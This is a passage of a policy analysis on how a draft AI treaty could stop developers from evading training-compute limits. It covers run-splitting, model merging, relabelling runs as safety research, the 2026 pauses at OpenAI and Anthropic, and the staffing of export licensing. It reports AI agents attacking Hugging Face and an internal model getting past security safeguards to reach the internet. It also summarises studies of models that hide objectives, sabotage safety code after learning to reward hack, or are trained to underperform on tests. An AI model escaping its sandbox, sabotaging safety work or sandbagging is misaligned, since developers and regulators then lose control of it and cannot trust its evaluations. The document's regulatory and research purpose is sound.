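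If the customer makes the second deposit on Tuesday, the bank doesn't add the two together. But splitting the deposits to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, according to *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)*, guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office. The FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, says the offense covers cash in any amount, at one or more banks and on one or more days. A shopkeeper who deposits each day's takings of $9,000 commits no offense, because the deposits have an ordinary purpose.

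The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison for structuring, or ten years if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Before Congress made structuring a specific offense in 1986, courts in several parts of the country didn't treat it as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted began challenging their convictions. Congress removed the requirement that September, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report. A training law should specify from the start whether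 prosecutors must prove that a developer knew splitting was illegal.

### A 10²⁴ FLOP effort in 102 parts

Suppose a developer wants to use 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty bans training, and splits the training into parts of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the level that requires approval. The developer would need 102 parts. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to run each part and about two years to run them all. With 102 such clusters, costing about $51 million in total, the developer could run all the parts in the same week.

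Scher and colleagues count a large-scale hyperparameter search as one training run, even though the developer trains many versions of a model with different settings to see which works best. For other projects, the regulator would have to decide when a new run begins. A restart alone can't count as a new run, because ordinary training often stops and resumes from a checkpoint.

The easiest case is a developer that trains one model in 102 successive parts, starting each part from the parameters that the last one produced. The final model is the product of all 10²⁴ FLOP, so the regulator should add the parts together, even if the developer waits a month between them or gives each version a new name.

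A rule needs more care when parts of a training run happen in parallel. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, make five copies and train each copy on different data with another 10²¹. Each copy would then have a total of 9 × 10²¹, which is below the approval level. If the developer merges the copies by averaging their parameters, the merged model will have taken 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is above it. Averaging takes very little compute and may not count as training under the draft's definition, so a rule would have to mention merging explicitly. It should also count the shared first stage only once, because adding up the five copies' totals would give 4.5 × 10²², more than three times the compute that the developer used.

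Data generated by another model is harder to count. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters writes 10 billion tokens of worked examples, and a developer uses them to train a model with 3 billion parameters. Generating the examples requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token, so it takes 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the smaller model takes another 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total is less than a tenth of the approval level, although the examples may transfer abilities that the larger model acquired through 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

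Adding the larger model's entire training compute to the smaller model's total would close this gap but cover far too many training runs. A hospital might use a large model to label X-ray reports and then train a tiny program to sort them. The web also contains a lot of AI-written text, so a developer could train on some without knowing it. A better rule would depend on whether the developer deliberately obtained a substantial amount of training data from a model above the limit, and on what the new model learned from it.

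Experiments that guide a final run contribute no parameters to it. A developer might spend 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP testing mixtures of data and then use the best mixture in a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Together they exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the developer published its findings, a competitor could use them without running the experiments itself, so it would be odd to count the experiments toward only the developer's model. Doing so would also discourage tests that make a model safer. It would be more sensible to count experiments toward the developer's yearly total than toward any one model.

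### Counting a model's ancestry

A regulator could count toward a new model's limit all the training of every earlier model whose parameters it uses. This would cover successive training runs and merged models, whatever the developer's motives. It would miss experiments and data generated by other models, since neither passes on parameters.

If applied strictly, a limit that counts all of a model's past training would also prohibit ordinary work. A shop that fine-tuned gpt-oss-120B to answer customers' questions would break a 10²⁴ limit at the first training step, because the original model already exceeds it. The regulator could avoid this by counting only training done since the pause began and setting a lower limit for additions to older models. The draft treaty already has such a lower limit, but it applies to each post-training run separately, and the article has no rule for adding successive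 runs together.

Even then, training compute added by someone else might count toward a developer's total. If one hobbyist adds 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to an open model and publishes the result, a second hobbyist who adds 2 × 10²¹ takes the model past 10²². Anyone who publishes a model would need to state how much compute has been added to it since the pause began. The second hobbyist could then choose an earlier version, but a false figure would be hard to check without the first hobbyist's records.

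### Adding up by developer and period

A yearly cap would cover experiments and unrelated models as well. If the cap used the export rule's multiple, a developer could do 12 times 10²² FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²³, in unreviewed runs each year. At that rate, an effort of 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than eight years. The regulator should apply the cap to any 12-month period rather than to each calendar year. Otherwise, a developer could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January.

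The obvious way around this cap is to set up more companies. The 2023 chip rule treats a buyer more strictly if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country, and a training rule could similarly count all companies under common control as one. It would still miss independent companies that secretly cooperate, and officials would need to know who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Officials would have to trace the remaining 4.5 million by other means.

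A large university could exceed the cap through harmless work. If 200 research groups each used 10²¹ FLOP a year, their total would be over the cap even though none of them had trained anything large. Another US cash-reporting rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), requires a business that receives cash in installments to combine payments for the same transaction or for "related transactions". A university could similarly combine runs that shared a model or a research plan and count the rest separately. Someone would have to decide which projects were related, and a group that wanted more compute would have a reason to describe its work as separate.

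### Limiting the size of a cluster

A limit on hardware slows a large training effort however the developer divides it into runs. But even the 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites can do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, 50 times the approval level, so such a limit can't replace a rule for adding up compute.

The draft is stricter about splitting chips than about splitting runs. It forbids governments from breaking up clusters to escape monitoring, and it forbids moving small stocks of chips between sites for that purpose. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work together on the same task. Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas the 2022 chip rule required all of its conditions to be met, so a developer can't escape monitoring simply by slowing the connection.

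Training across separate sites no longer needs a very fast connection. Each site can train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates with the others. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used this approach to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with computers on three continents. By the standard formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the draft's approval level but less than a tenth of its ban. Distributed training therefore works at a moderate scale, but this run does not show that anyone could train a frontier model across many small sites.

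Barnett thinks distributed training is one of the main ways that small, unmonitored clusters could produce a dangerous model, and he suggests limiting each cluster's memory. In a common setup, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a cluster at the draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes could hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. A larger model would not fit at one site, and spreading it across several would require much more communication. The limit offers less protection if smaller models become dangerous or engineers find ways to train with less memory.

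Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, five of which restrict how fast chips can communicate. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider communication speed too complex and variable to be the main trigger for a pause, but useful as a secondary check. The A800 supports their view, because a limit on interconnect speed alone would have covered the A100 and H100 but not the chips with slower interconnects.

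Cluster limits also affect people who aren't training anything. A company with 20 H100s might use them only to run an existing model for its staff, and a physics department might use them for simulations. Under the draft, both could keep using their chips remotely after moving them to a monitored facility. This would be inconvenient, but much less so than losing access to them.

### Prohibiting division by purpose

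An anti-avoidance clause could forbid anyone to split up training to stay below a limit. This could cover schemes the drafters didn't foresee, including secret cooperation between companies. The offense should require that the developer has split a larger project, so a laboratory could still reduce its total compute or stop training early.

It is hard to prove that a developer split up its training to stay under the limit, because engineers also have good reasons to train in stages, such as testing a model before spending more on it. Inspectors would need a planning document, a message or a pattern that was hard to explain otherwise, such as 102 runs that each used 99 percent of the allowance. A developer that kept its plans vague might escape the rule, while a cautious academic might abandon useful work for fear that two similar projects would look suspicious. Developers should therefore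 be able to describe a project in advance and get a binding answer about how to count it.

Together, the repairs might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. A model's total includes all training since the pause of every model whose parameters it uses. Each earlier run counts once. A developer must calculate the total before training or merging models, and needs approval if it will exceed 10²² FLOP.
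2. The total includes the compute used to generate training data for the model. A developer needs approval before deliberately taking more than 1 percent of its training data from a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the data only label examples for a narrow task.
3. A developer and all companies under common control may use 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in unapproved runs in any 12 months, including experiments. Unrelated university groups have separate allowances.
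4. Nobody may divide a project for the purpose of avoiding these limits. Reducing its total compute is not division.
5. The regulator will answer a written question about counting within ten days, and a developer that gave accurate information may rely on the answer.

| Project | Result |
|---|---|
| A start-up trains three unrelated chemistry models with 8 × 10²¹ FLOP each | No approval needed, and it has used a fifth of its yearly allowance |
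| A laboratory merges the five copies described above | Approval needed before merging |
| A company runs 20 experiments of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year | Approval needed from the 16th experiment |
| A laboratory cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to 9 × 10²¹ and stops there | No approval needed |
| Two independent companies secretly train halves of one project and merge them | A breach of rule 4, and of rule 1 if the merged total exceeds 10²² FLOP |

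The third result could slow a safe company, but it would at least bring a large research program to the regulator's attention. The fifth depends on someone discovering the arrangement. Like the other limits, the allowance would have to fall as algorithms improved.

### Large gains from little training

Even perfect counting would not control improvements that need little training. In early 2025, a team that included Stanford researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The fine-tuned model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on some competition mathematics. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which at the speed assumed in the draft treaty is at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/400 of the approval level.

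This means that a FLOP limit is much better at controlling the creation of strong base models than at controlling changes to existing ones. It doesn't show that a tiny run can turn any model into a frontier system, because the starting model already had much of the necessary knowledge and mathematics is only one kind of ability.

Developers can also improve a model's results without training, by letting it work on each question for longer. Barnett argues that if this produced dangerous abilities, governments might have to monitor how models are used. But if it took a lot of compute, it might be practical only on large clusters that officials already monitored. A regulator could also require a license for any modified model that scored above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities, however little compute the modification took. Many small developers can't run such tests, so the regulator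 would probably have to provide them.

### Relabeling the purpose of a run

A developer can also leave its compute unchanged and describe the run differently. For example, it could add medical journals to a general model's training data and apply for the draft treaty's medical exception. This would be harder to punish than reporting a false compute figure, because the description would be true but incomplete.

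Before 2022, U.S. controls on Americans' support for foreign weapons programs generally applied only if the person knew about the prohibited use. The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security said China's policy of combining civilian and military industry made such uses harder to recognise, so in 2022 it required Americans to get a license before supporting the most advanced chip production in China, even if they couldn't determine what the chips were for. A training regulator could likewise ignore the stated purpose of any run large enough to produce a dangerous general model.

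The 2023 chip rule exempted chips that the maker did not design or market for data centers, but only if their performance was below 4,800. This ceiling limited what a company could gain by describing a chip as not meant for data centers. Similarly, an exception for medical AI could relax the review of a 5 × 10²² FLOP run without lifting the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Under the rule on low-value exports, an exporter can't lower the value of a controlled product by subtracting parts that wouldn't need a license on their own. A similar safeguard for training should prevent a developer whose run used 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, half of it on medical text, from reporting only the other half as general training.

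Officials could also test whether the finished model matched its stated purpose. Suppose a group of hospitals trained a medical model that turned out to write software far better than any model developers could train without approval. The regulator could withhold the medical exception and review it as a general model. The test should allow for some general ability, because a model that explains a diagnosis to patients has to understand ordinary language. "Safety research" would be harder to test this way, since a safety team may need a model with the same abilities that worry the regulator.

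A company's purpose can also change after an honest application. It might train a model to read medical records and later find that insurers will pay more for a general assistant. Its permission should cover only the original use, and it should need a new review before it trains the model further or sells it for something else. These restrictions would not help once the company had published the parameters, so a company whose run was approved because of its purpose should probably keep them private.

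## The 2026 slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic: what was allowed to continue

A developer that wanted to keep training during a pause could label the work "safety research", and outsiders couldn't easily check whether the label was accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2026, when each stopped some of its own work and had to decide what could continue. No law required them to stop, and most of the evidence about what they did comes from the companies themselves. Still, their decisions are the closest thing so far to a trial of general authorizations during a pause.

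| Slowdown | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Frontier models running code or using the internet in research clusters, some frontier training, and the largest reinforcement learning runs | Smaller training runs, other research and product work |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and external cyber evaluations | Other reinforcement learning |
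| OpenAI, from September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Use without tools, and work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pre-training of its next model, and the general release of some frontier models | Smaller research projects, safety and security work, and other product releases |

In every case the company decided for itself when to restart.

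### Sorting work by its surroundings

OpenAI's first slowdown began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. Halting this inference also delayed training, because reinforcement learning depends on agents attempting tasks. The company soon restored a more restricted way to execute code. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time, allowing some to resume and requiring changes to others.

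OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its Astra model, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, according to its *Path to Astra*. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on August 28. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI applied stricter rules to Astra itself. In early August, it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and paused internal activities that did not meet new security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Some Astra training soon met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads stayed on hold until staff could move them to upgraded systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training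 run on hold over cyber risks*.

OpenAI therefore sorted its work mainly by what a model could reach during a run and how secure the site was. A training regulator could copy this fairly easily, since an inspector can check whether a cluster has an internet connection. OpenAI also considered size, but a published rule would need to define "smaller-scale" with a number. The security test covers only part of the danger, because a well-isolated run can still produce a model that is dangerous once it leaves the site.

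Safety research was also subject to these controls. Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.) Safety teams can therefore move sooner, but they still have to meet the standard. This makes sense when the worry is an agent escaping, since that can happen in a safety experiment too.

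The second pause was broader. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. According to the Press Trust of India, the company stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The breach came about three weeks after the large August restart, and it isn't clear whether the affected run had met the new requirements. Still, the breach is a reason to doubt that a regulator could approve a site once and stop watching it.

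Anthropic made a similar distinction in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks, tools and rewards with which a model practises, so the company could, for example, pause one in which an agent attacks computer networks and keep another in which it solves geometry problems. This is more precise than stopping all reinforcement learning, but it requires someone to judge which environments are risky, and Anthropic was judging environments it wanted to use.

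Outsiders can't be sure how much training OpenAI stopped. Its written account describes a pause of "certain frontier training", while a spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said "everything was paused". The spokesperson was probably speaking loosely. A regulator would need the list of halted jobs to determine how much stopped.

### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller internal research and development continues. According to Mynavi News, the company wants the time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision,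 and that he called six weeks "substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of people from its training and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and is now moving well over 100. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If these figures are right, the delay involved some real work as well as a later start date.

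The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But it notes that the company's share prospectus, filed on October 26, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The prospectus is weaker evidence that Anthropic needed the time for safety or would otherwise have started training on the date it gave.

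The newsletter also notes that products kept coming out. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, after it had disclosed the delay. But it postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and Business Today reports that it put off the general release of some models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. A government pause that stopped only pre-training would let developers keep improving and selling their existing models.

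Anthropic is experimenting with waiting 14 days after training ends before it uses a new model to improve later ones. The wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. Safety and security teams are exempt, but they can't use the model until the company approves it for internal use.

The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement. Suppose each new model takes *T* days to build with the help of the last one, and the developer must first wait *W* days. A generation then takes

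*T* + *W*

If *T* is 120 days, a 14-day wait lengthens each generation by about 12 percent, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 75 percent. If AI assistance cut *T* to 10 days, the same waits would make each generation 2.4 times and 10 times as long. Even with instant training, a developer could complete at most 26 generations a year with the 14-day wait and about four with the 90-day wait. A fixed wait therefore has a weak effect on today's development but a fairly strong one on a runaway process.

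The sum overstates the current effect, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The rule also depends on someone deciding whether a model "advances the frontier". A company could reach the same capabilities by releasing several modest upgrades, none of which seemed to qualify.

### What Amodei wants in law

Amodei proposes requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve later ones, and letting the responsible agency extend that period. The Straits Times notes that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and he says Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

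He would also require a risk assessment when a developer starts to train a new frontier model, which would give officials something like a license application. Officials could block a model's training, internal use or release if mandatory tests showed an unacceptable risk to society, or if the model reached a set level of capability without safety and security to match. In effect, a developer could train freely until its model crossed a capability threshold, and would then need to satisfy a regulator.

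A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress set a much higher threshold for blocking a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the bill, citing a Politico report of October 16. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cost over $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

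The word "imminent" would matter more than the dollar figure if officials wanted to stop a training run. Suppose a planned run had a 1 percent chance of producing a model that would kill a million people. The expected loss would be 10,000 lives, but the model doesn't exist yet, and any harm might be a year away. A judge could reasonably find that the harm wasn't imminent. Officials might be able to use the bill against a finished model that had started attacking hospitals, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which runs to allow.

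In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a blog post that collects reactions, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the agency would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. He thinks the bill could make it harder than it is now to block a dangerous model, partly because it would stop states from doing so.

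Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI is more favorable, calling the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July. He sees an honest argument for a narrow shutdown power, since a president who disliked one company could abuse a broad one. Anthropic had an obvious reason to worry about that after the June order. But requiring a judge's approval protects against such abuse without a standard as high as imminent catastrophe.

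The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders directly against a developer, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The Act's text, also published by that office, sets the threshold for a covered model at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This is a useful precedent for including the compute from a model's earlier training, though 10²⁶ FLOP is a hundred times the draft treaty's threshold for a ban.

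Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said ideas such as pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could become legislation. That would explain why the bill had no waiting period, but not why it set a high bar for blocking a model.

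### Who checks the line around safety work

The 14-day wait depends on a distinction between research that makes models safer and research that makes them more capable, and Anthropic decides which is which. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge this distinction but doesn't say that anyone will verify the 14-day wait or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. It quotes Amodei's remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

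The most promising answer so far is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September Amodei said Anthropic would give these evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

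An evaluator could check a sample of the jobs run during the waiting period. Suppose 2,000 jobs use a new model during the 14 days, all labelled as safety work, but 40 are capability research. If the evaluator examines 100 at random and can recognise a false label, the chance of finding at least one is about 87 percent. If only ten jobs have false labels, the chance falls to about 40 percent. This method would require the company to log every job and the evaluator to choose the sample.

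Evaluators' access is still a problem. In his commentary on the November essay, thezvi writes that companies have given evaluators some access but don't let them see everything an employee can, partly to protect intellectual property. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redaction is reasonable in a public report, but a regulator that relied on evaluators to police a safety exemption should get the unredacted version.

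The October bill would have required evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Companies could have paid the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock objected that the bill would register evaluators without licensing them. He expects unlicensed firms to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A developer choosing who would check its "safety" label would also be tempted to pick such a firm.

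### What safety researchers train

Much safety research, such as testing a finished model, needs no training. The research that does involve training falls into three main kinds, which differ a lot in what they produce.

Interpretability researchers train tools to read a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers the model produces at each stage of processing text. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few recognisable features, perhaps one for French text and one for an error in code. The autoencoder cannot write an essay or plan an attack, and training it leaves the original model unchanged.

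These tools can take a surprising amount of compute. In 2024 Google DeepMind released hundreds of them for its Gemma 2 models as *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). The company said the project used about 15 percent as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was trained on 8 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, that model took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so *Gemma Scope* took about 6.5 × 10²². The paper's own estimate, just over a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3, is almost the same.

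The project's total training compute is more than six times the level at which the draft treaty requires approval, but no single tool comes close to that level. One of the largest has about 7.5 billion parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The project's need for approval would therefore depend on whether officials counted it as one training run or as hundreds.

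A second group of researchers fine-tunes models to behave better, for example to refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of examples takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while reinforcement learning for a frontier model can take far more than the approval level. The result is a working model, often the one the company intends to sell.

In the third kind of work, researchers create deliberately flawed models, known as model organisms, to study how a fault arises and whether they can detect it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of the time on a selected set of those questions. The effect was weaker in a 32-billion-parameter open model. Training that model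 on the data once would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming 500 tokens per example, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the approval level.

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| All of *Gemma Scope* | 6.5 × 10²² | Tools that read existing models |
| One of its largest tools | 7 × 10²⁰ | One such tool |
| Safety fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model (illustrative) | 4 × 10¹⁸ | A better-behaved model |
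| Insecure-code fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model | 6 × 10¹⁷ | A deliberately flawed model |

Compute is a bad guide to risk for the projects in the table. The project that uses the most compute has the products that can do the least on their own, and the one that uses the least produces a model that nobody should deploy.

### Does safety research make models more capable?

The case for authorizing this work in advance is that safety research is the main use for the time a pause provides, and licensing delays would reduce that time. In September Amodei argued that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used them to improve alignment. A team that ran eight experiments in sequence during a two-year pause and waited 30 days for permission each time would spend about a third of the pause waiting.

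The kinds of work also depend on each other. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. Measuring how well those methods worked required a flawed model, so a pause that blocked training such models would leave researchers with untested tools.

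The first argument against a safety exemption is that it would have covered one of the field's most commercially valuable advances, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, which began largely as alignment research, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the ones they prefer. When OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, this stage took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, under 2 percent of the compute used to pre-train it. OpenAI soon used the same method to make ChatGPT.

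Safety work and capabilities work still overlap in 2026. Anthropic is revising its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data to improve alignment, and both also determine how capable its models become. OpenAI lists stronger alignment training among the changes it made during its August pause. This was sensible, but it also helped enable more frontier training. The staff Anthropic moved to safety teams came from the teams that train its models, which suggests that the skills overlap as well.

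Some experiments require capability training. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model learns to cheat on programming tasks. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on Anthropic's real coding environments. The model then misbehaved in other ways too, and it tried to sabotage safety research code in 12 percent of trials. The result is valuable because the environments were real, but a company could use the same environments, without the cheating, to train a model to program better.

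Interpretability research carries less risk of this kind, though its findings can still help capability researchers. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a new type of language model, designed partly by testing what existing models did badly. One of those tests came from interpretability work on how models copy patterns. Such a modest and indirect benefit seems a poor reason to make every interpretability team apply for a license.

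A single "safety research" class would be too broad, because the argument for standing permission is strongest for reading tools and weakest for behavioral fine-tuning of frontier models. Small flawed models fall in between, though case-by-case review still makes sense for flawed versions of the most capable models.

### Conditions that could separate safety work from the rest

A regulator could require anyone using the safety authorization to start from an existing model instead of training a new base model. This rule is easy to check from the first saved parameters, and it removes the largest source of new capability. Without exceptions, it would also prevent some good research. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models resisted later attempts to teach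 them the dangerous material. Each took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train by the standard formula, and the researchers couldn't have done the experiment by adapting a finished model. Such projects would need individual licenses, probably with a presumption of approval at that size.

For reading tools, the regulator could also require that training leave the original model's parameters unchanged. A developer could prove this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the model before and after training, since changing even one parameter would change the fingerprint. With that condition, the compute limit could be high. All of *Gemma Scope* would fit within the yearly allowance of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP suggested earlier for unapproved runs.

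Keeping weights private suits some projects better than others. A flawed version of a frontier model should stay in a secure cluster, because anyone who stole it would have the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Reading tools are most useful when universities can download them. A small flawed model based on a public model adds little danger unless its training included harmful knowledge, and other scientists need a copy to check the result. The rule could depend on the starting model, so that work on private weights stays private and work on public weights may be shared after a check of the training data.

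A duty to publish would discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety work, because they would have to share what they discovered with competitors. But publication also spreads any method that makes models more capable, and during a pause that could do more harm than leaving the method with one company. It would be safer to require a full report to the regulator within, say, 60 days, and let officials withhold from publication any details that would help someone train a stronger model. The regulator would then need staff who could recognise such details.

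Finally, an independent laboratory could test a model's general abilities before and after the safety training. If they had risen by more than a set amount, the developer would have to seal the new version and apply for a license. This addresses the actual worry, a rise in general ability, regardless of what the researchers intended. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, is a loose technical precedent. It compared scores on safety tests with general ability across many models and found that several supposed measures of safety mostly tracked capability, while others did not.

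Such a check can miss small gains. If a model answers 60 percent of 1,000 questions correctly and is retested on a different 1,000 after a change, a difference of up to about four points could easily be due to chance. Ten successive "safety" changes worth three points each might therefore all pass. The developer should compare each version with the model from the start of the pause, as well as with the previous version.

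Deliberately flawed models are an exception, because researchers may train a model to do badly on tests to learn whether anyone can tell. Its scores would fall while its real abilities stayed the same or improved. The developer would have to declare the flaw and give the laboratory the prompt or further training method that restores the hidden abilities. If neither restores them, the regulator should treat the model as at least as capable as the one it came from.

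## How many applications a training regulator would receive

Individual review works only if officials have time to read the applications. No government licenses AI training, so nobody knows how many applications a training regulator would receive. The best available comparison is the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which publishes figures on its export licensing.

### What BIS handles in a year

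The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 license applications in fiscal year 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. It approved 85 percent, denied 2 percent and returned 13 percent without a decision, taking 38 days on average. That volume was fairly typical, since the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) counted 189,814 applications over the previous five years, or about 38,000 a year.

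In 2023, disagreements between departments sent only 614 cases to the Operating Committee, and 45 of those went higher. The high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers were lenient, because most companies don't apply if they expect a refusal. BIS and export lawyers gave this reason to Export Compliance Daily (2024) when explaining approvals of sales to blacklisted Chinese buyers.

BIS also answered 3,700 requests to classify a product, taking 201 days on average. A training regulator that promised to answer questions about counting compute within ten days, as in the sample rules on run-splitting, would need extra staff to do so.

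The division of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Yearly applications rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, which took the number per position from about 114 to 174. Not everyone in the division reviews licenses, and reviewers in other departments do part of the work, so these ratios are only a rough guide to workload.

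GAO found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan and that its workload figures did not show how long each task took. It also found that other departments sometimes recommended denying an application just to start a dispute, which would give them access to information that BIS kept in a separate system. A training regulator could avoid some of these disputes by giving every reviewer the same file.

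### The delays of 2025

Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS began pausing many reviews around February 5, 2025. By August thousands of applications were waiting, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025).

People inside and outside the bureau disagree about the causes. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story from April 2026, reports that nearly a fifth of the licensing division's 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. Several people said Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. A person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog, and attributed the drop in processed licenses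 partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications.

A drop in applications would explain why BIS made fewer decisions, but not why its queue grew. According to the same story, the number of processed licenses fell by about 25 percent. If BIS had kept pace with applications in 2024, these two figures would mean that it received about 4,000 more applications in 2025 than it processed. The estimate relies on unnamed sources, but it fits the reports of thousands of stalled cases.

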